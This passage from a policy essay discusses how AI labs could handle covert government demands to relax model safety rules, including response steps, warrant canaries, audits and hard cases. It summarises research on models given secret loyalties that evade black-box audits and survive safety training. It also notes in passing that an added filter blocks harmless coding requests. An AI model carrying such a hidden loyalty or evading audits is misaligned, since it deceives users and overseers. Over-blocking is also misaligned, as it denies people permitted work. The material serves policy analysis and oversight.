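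This absence of evidence is less reassuring because secret demands can take years to surface. The British notice to Apple leaked within weeks, but Qwest's refusal took more than four years to become public, and Yahoo's name took more than five. American defence agencies have used Claude only since 2024. A secret demand made in 2025 would come out in 2030 or 2031 if it stayed hidden as long as Yahoo's name did.

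Suppose each covert demand has a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) of becoming public within two years. If a government made three such demands, the chance that none would surface in that time is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. If it made ten, the chance is under 3 per cent. The absence of any disclosure is therefore decent evidence that covert demands are not routine, but poor evidence that there haven't been a few isolated ones. The calculation assumes that demands leak independently, but several demands to one lab, handled by the same few people with security clearances, might all stay secret together.

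The chance of discovery also depends on which model the demand concerns. Outside researchers constantly test public models and might notice if one began refusing fewer requests, though they would not learn why. They cannot test a version that a lab supplies only to a government.

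## How should an AI lab respond to a covert demand to change its safety policies?

A lab can respond to a covert demand with the methods Yahoo and Lavabit used, but it has more at stake and less law to rely on. Those firms were protecting messages and records, while a change to a lab's safety policy would affect what its model does from then on, and for whom.

### Why this differs from a demand for data

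A change to a model's rules can affect everyone who uses the model, whereas a demand for data usually concerns a particular customer. *Conflict of interest*, an essay by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), points out that offices in every branch of the US government now use the same handful of models. Even a small bias in which policy options a model lists first could affect many memos.

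Outsiders may not notice the change. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that testers who could only question a model rarely discovered a loyalty hidden in it. The FAI essay describes another experiment, in which auditors uncovered a planted goal only when they had the training data and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

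The change may also last, because training is harder to undo than an edit to a contract. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites experiments in which hidden behaviour survived safety training and traits passed from one model to another through filtered training data. Since labs increasingly use models to help build the next ones, a change made to please one official could remain after that official leaves government.

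The law also gives a lab less help in refusing a policy change than in refusing a request for data. A provider that gets an informal request for a customer's emails can often say that the Stored Communications Act forbids it to comply. No comparable statute stops a lab from rewriting its own rules, so the lab's own decision may be the only obstacle. A defendant can sometimes contest evidence from a search, but no one receives notice when a model becomes more willing to do something. However, a lab can reverse a policy change if it has kept track of what it changed, whereas it can't take back data that it has handed over.

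The extreme case is a model with a secret loyalty, which the research agenda defines as one that someone has intentionally made to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. Lamerton and Roger credit Tom Davidson and colleagues with arguing that such loyalties to institutional leaders could enable coups carried out with AI. Most real requests would probably be more mundane, such as dropping a clause for one agency. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes how the public and the market can scrutinise open instructions because they appear in a published document. Neither kind of covert change would be subject to that scrutiny.

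Most security advice assumes that the attacker is an outsider or a rogue employee. *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, aims to keep AI systems free from "secret or unauthorized modifications". Its profile of state attackers lists network intrusion, recruited insiders, compromised suppliers and social engineering, but not a phone call to a manager with the authority to approve the change. A change made that way would be secret but authorised, and a security team looking for intruders would miss it.

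### The response, step by step

1. Whoever takes the call writes down the time, the official's name and the request, agrees to nothing, and passes the matter to a lawyer. The lawyer replies the same day, as Yahoo's did in 2007. The reply asks which statute the official relies on, exactly what the lab must change, for which models and users, for how long, and whether any law requires secrecy.
2. The lawyer informs the board and outside counsel. An official who has persuaded one executive shouldn't thereby get the change. The research agenda advises labs to trust nobody by default with access to the training process, executives included, and the same rule suits policy changes. The lab should find lawyers with security clearances before it needs them, although the FBI refused to show Twitter's cleared lawyer the evidence against his client.
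3. Until an order arrives, the lab changes nothing because of the request. It also freezes the rule in question. Anyone who wants to change that rule for some other reason has to write the reason down and get the board's approval, because a convenient independent reason is otherwise likely to turn up.
4. If an order arrives, counsel checks whether the power it names covers the demand. The lab then obeys the order or contests it. If it contests, it raises every objection before the first judge, which Lavabit failed to do, and asks the judge to suspend the order in the meantime.
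5. The lab publishes what the law allows, and does so completely. Anthropic had to add to its first account of the June jailbreak 18 days later.
6. The lab files the rest for later release: the demand, its replies, and a list of the model versions affected. Yahoo's letters were persuasive in 2014 because its lawyer had written them in 2007. The list of versions also lets engineers undo the change and check whether later models inherited it.

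Even a formal order may come with little explanation. In June, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*. A lab should therefore ask again for reasons after it receives the order.

A lab can publicly agree to a request that it thinks is a good idea or can at least accept. OpenAI did roughly this when officials asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Two days before the launch, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the request and said that such a process should not become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and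 Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and by 8 July the government had lifted the restrictions (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

That took 12 days, compared with 18 for Anthropic's formal order, and the public knew about the request from the start. But no official had to cite a legal power, so OpenAI had nothing to challenge in court. Open agreement is a much better check on officials than quiet agreement, but a weaker one than a formal order.

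### Do published commitments help?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, sets "red lines" for all deployments, including that nobody should use the models for mass surveillance. OpenAI also promises to be open when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example because of local laws, but this promise covers only its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It doesn't cover a version built for an intelligence agency, where a covert demand is most likely. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged.

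In its separate principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI rules out support for mass domestic surveillance and for uses that evade legal oversight. It promises a set process for applying the principles, with past decisions serving as precedents. An employee who receives a covert demand can point to that process. However, the principles define the banned surveillance as "unauthorized or unconstrained", which may not cover the lawful analysis of data the government has bought, the use that worried Amodei. OpenAI also says it will share the precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations, so outsiders may never see how it applied the principles.

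Critics have similar doubts about the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, objects that the constitution gives directions to the model but no assurances to users. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* calls it "an alignment tool rather than a binding statement" of the company's beliefs. If so, a lab could make a side agreement with an agency without changing its constitution.

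At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major US AI companies also promised governments that they would maintain and follow their safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the precautions to take at each, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Complying with a demand to release a model before its tests are finished would break that promise, but lifting a surveillance restriction for one agency probably would not.

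A promise to follow the law isn't enough. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* concedes that its earlier proposal, a requirement that government AI systems obey the law, leaves gaps because a system can exploit loopholes while acting legally. An official who wants a safety rule relaxed may well be asking for something lawful, so the lab's own rule has to be stricter than the statute to make a difference.

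A lab should publish its limits and defend them in public before anyone asks it to drop them. The best evidence that public commitments matter comes from Anthropic's lawsuits, in which Judge Lin protected the company's public criticism of the government. Neither court gave Anthropic a right to its contract terms, so a lab should expect public commitments to protect its speech better than its contracts.

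### A canary for behaviour rules

A lab could attach a warrant canary to its published rules. It might read, "Since 1 January 2027, no government has asked us to change these rules for any version of our models and keep the request secret." The lab would reissue the statement every quarter, alongside a log of the date and reason for every change to the rules.

The canary covers only secret demands because government testers now examine new models before launch and will often suggest changes. If it covered every suggestion, the lab would have to withdraw it at the first review. The phrase "any version" matters because a lab could otherwise keep the statement true by changing only the model it supplies to one agency.

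No gag order applies to an informal demand, so the lab could announce it. A canary, a signed statement renewed every three months that the lab has received no such demand, still makes quiet compliance harder, because an executive who agrees to keep a request secret has to take the statement down or sign a false one at the next renewal. Sayari has lawyers oversee each version of its *Warrant Canary* and warns readers that a change in any line may be a signal. A lab would need the same care, since late updates and careless rewording made other canaries hard to interpret.

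If a lab receives a formal secret order, its canary has the same untested legal standing as any other canary. A lab with classified contracts has a further problem, because negotiating such a contract may involve the kind of request that the lab uses the canary to deny. The lab would have to state openly that the canary excludes those contracts. If the government permits, the lab could also publish how many of them relax its ordinary rules.

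### Auditors, whistleblowers and investors

FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, another version of the same essay, makes the most direct case for outside audits. A lab that regularly lets independent experts test for hidden changes can truthfully tell an official that they would detect one, so the official is less likely to ask. But every institution now positioned to evaluate the leading models is part of the executive branch, which also controls contracts, export licences for chips and antitrust enforcement. The essay argues that officials don't need to make threats, since a firm that depends on a regulator learns to anticipate what the regulator wants. It recommends that Congress set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, and that independent researchers begin by testing commercial models in the meantime.

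Auditors strongly deter a lab from planting a hidden loyalty in a model, but only weakly deter it from relaxing a rule. If a lab's managers agree not to enforce a contract clause, the model doesn't change, so testing it won't reveal the agreement. The auditor also needs the log of policy changes and the right to ask staff about it. Auditing classified versions requires a security clearance as well, which the executive branch grants.

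Most earlier secret programs and demands became public because someone disclosed them, as with PRISM, AT&T's locked room and the British notice to Apple. A lab can make disclosure less dangerous for its staff by promising in employment contracts that it will not sue or dismiss anyone who reports an undisclosed policy change to the board, the auditors or a congressional oversight committee. That gives staff a lawful way to report informal demands. The promise cannot protect someone who publishes classified information, as Snowden did, and a lab that said otherwise would mislead its staff.

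Securities law is less likely to bring a covert demand to light. Nvidia disclosed the government letters restricting its exports because they put large sales at risk. Relaxing a safety rule for one agency may cost a lab nothing, or even bring in revenue, so a publicly traded lab would often have no duty to report it. Its filings are more likely to reveal retaliation after it refuses.

### Agreements among labs

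After Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use", an article on Just Security urged the leading AI companies to jointly reject "carte-blanche access". It argued that supplying AI for unrestricted military use would expose them to lasting reputational and legal risks, and cited the damage Facebook suffered over ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. The companies did not act together, and OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

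Competing labs may be unwilling to refuse jointly, and if they agreed not to sell on certain terms, the government they had refused could bring an antitrust case against them. A promise about procedure would be easier to keep. Each lab could promise not to act on unwritten requests and to publish any request for secrecy that it may lawfully reveal.

An example with invented numbers suggests that publishing a covert demand matters more than refusing it. Suppose five labs could each meet an official's demand, and each would refuse with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If refusals stay private, the official can ask each lab in turn. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the official gets a secret deal about 67 per cent of the time. If every lab that refuses also publishes the request, the demand becomes public after the first refusal. The official then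 gets a secret deal only if the first lab agrees, a 20 per cent chance. The official might still reach a public deal with a rival, as the Pentagon did, but customers and Congress would know about it.

### One telephone call, three outcomes

Suppose a lab's contract with the government forbids using its model to analyse bulk records of Americans' movements. An official at one agency calls a vice-president he knows at the lab. He says the restriction is holding up important work and asks the lab to lift it for his agency and tell no one.

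The vice-president might agree. The easiest way to do so is to assure the official that the lab will not enforce the clause, which leaves the model unchanged and gives outside testers nothing to find. If the model itself refuses the work, engineers have to prepare a looser version, and perhaps a dozen people then know about the arrangement. Months later another agency hears about it and wants the same, and the lab has no good reason to treat that agency differently. The official also knows that the lab's published policy is no longer true, which makes the next request harder to refuse.

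If a covert demand leaks, the lab may have no document showing that anyone made it. The official could deny having asked, or boast about it, as Bondi did over ICEBlock. Written requests can also matter legally, as they did in 2008, when the telecom carriers' immunity depended on having them from the government.

Suppose the vice-president refers the call to a lawyer, who writes back that afternoon asking for the legal basis. The agency may never answer, or may keep asking without naming a power. The official who called may not have a formal power, or may not want to explain its use to colleagues. When Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to go to the FISA court, it declined, but the talks continued until Qwest ended them in late 2004. If the agency replies that it only wants different contract terms, the two sides can negotiate in writing, with the agency's lawyers involved. If it responds with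 a threat, the letter is evidence that the lab had asked for the legal basis.

If an official makes the demand over an ordinary telephone line, the lab can probably publish it. Officials are not allowed to discuss classified matters on such a line, so the demand is unlikely to be classified. Counsel should still ask whether it is classified before the lab publishes, because publishing classified information could be a crime.

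In the last version, a secret surveillance directive arrives three weeks later. Directives cover the communications of foreigners abroad, so the lab's lawyers would argue to the FISA court that this one cannot authorise the analysis of Americans' movements. The court might agree. If it did not, the lab would have to begin complying, perhaps while it appealed, as Yahoo did. It should limit the change to a separate version for that agency. If the directive were served in January 2027 and stayed secret for as long as Yahoo's name did, the public would learn about it in September 2032.

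| | Quiet compliance | Refusal | Secret order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One executive | The agency, which has to drop the demand or use a formal power | A judge |
| Who knows | A few people on each side | The lab's board and lawyers, and the public if the lab publishes | The judge, government lawyers, the lab's counsel and a few staff |
| What changes | The restriction lapses for one agency, with no end date | Nothing | What the order specifies |
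| What record survives | Possibly none | The lawyer's letter and any reply | A sealed court file |
| Main risk to the lab | Exposure without legal protection | Lost business and retaliation | Fines for disobedience and years of silence |

A secret order is the worst outcome for the lab's users in the short run, since the agency may get the analysis without anyone outside knowing. It is still better than quiet compliance, because a judge has limited what the agency can demand and there is a record that someone can examine.

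### Hard cases

An urgent security flaw is the easiest exception to defend. If officials tell a lab that hackers are exploiting a weakness in its model, the lab should fix it that day without waiting for a statute, as it would if a student had reported the flaw. The lab can prepare by letting one executive and one lawyer approve a temporary fix together, with a report to the board within a day. It should still ask for the request in writing, even if the letter comes after the fix. Without a written record, outsiders cannot check Sacks's claim that Anthropic turned down an informal request before the June order.

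The decision is harder when a government wants a model to be *safer*. Refusing seems perverse, and the lab may agree with the officials. But "safety" can mean many things. Apple removed ICEBlock because of concerns about the safety of immigration agents, and officials could ask a lab on the same grounds to stop its model from answering questions about where raids are happening. The filter that Anthropic added in June also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so extra caution can make a model less useful.

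New safeguards may also be difficult to remove. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* calls the ones added in June "de facto regulation" that Anthropic could not loosen even if it wanted to. This is probably too strong, but Lutnick did reserve the right to bring the controls back. The lab should therefore treat a request for more caution like any other outside suggestion, by assessing the evidence itself, making the change if it is convinced, and saying publicly who asked.

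The strongest practical objection to this policy is that refusal may not stop the surveillance if a rival will comply. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows how quickly this can happen. But a lab that refuses publicly still alerts everyone that officials are probably asking its competitors for the same thing. Legislators can then question those competitors, as Senator Wyden did when he asked Google and Meta about British notices. Every lab could also argue that "someone else will do it," so that argument would justify complying with any demand.

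A small lab may not survive retaliation. Anthropic had enough money and customers to fight in two courts, and by then its model was so useful that agencies kept asking for it. A lab that gets most of its revenue from the government may have to give in. It can still insist on a written demand and reply in writing that it is complying because of the threat. Under *Bantam Books*, compliance under threat is not voluntary, so the reply preserves a legal claim that the lab would lose by agreeing quietly, at least if the demand concerns speech. A lab can lower the risk beforehand by finding other customers. If it refuses, it should offer to help the agency move to another supplier, as Amodei did, so that officials can't plausibly call the refusal sabotage.

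In an authoritarian state, insisting on an order achieves much less. If judges will approve whatever the security service asks for, officials can get an order easily, so requiring one stops few demands. A refusal may also put local staff in danger. Before any demand arrives, the lab has to keep model weights, encryption keys and people with access to them out of the country, and be ready to withdraw. OpenAI says in its partnership principles that it gives priority to governments with accountability and meaningful oversight, and that it may suspend or end a partnership that no longer meets its standards. A lab that stays in such a market should publish how the local version differs from the others. A lab based in such a state can do little, and its foreign customers should assume that it complies.

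Few states fit neatly into either group. Courts in a democracy can defer heavily to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case. The policy is still worth following in such a democracy, because a deferential court usually publishes a reasoned opinion, and a dissenting judge can show where the reasoning fails.

### When quiet cooperation is justified

A lab can reasonably cooperate in secret for a while if all of the following are true:

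- It would make the change under its published rules even if no official had asked.
- Publicity would itself cause harm, for example by telling attackers about a flaw that engineers have not yet fixed.
- The change does not loosen a limit on the government that is asking for it.
- The lab records the request, informs the board and an outside auditor at once, and sets a date for telling the public.

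Fixing an exploited flaw meets all four conditions. So does keeping the details of a dangerous-capability test secret, if the lab discloses that the test took place and when it will review the secrecy. The surveillance request in the telephone call fails the third condition whatever the official's reasons, because the people whose records the agency wants to analyse cannot object to a change they do not know about.

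Anthropic's decision to cut off the South Korean telecommunications company is more borderline. Even if officials asked for it, the lab could still argue that deciding who may use a dangerous model is its job, and that the change did not loosen its limits on the US government. But the public learned about the decision from the press, whereas a lab following these conditions would have set its own date for announcing it.
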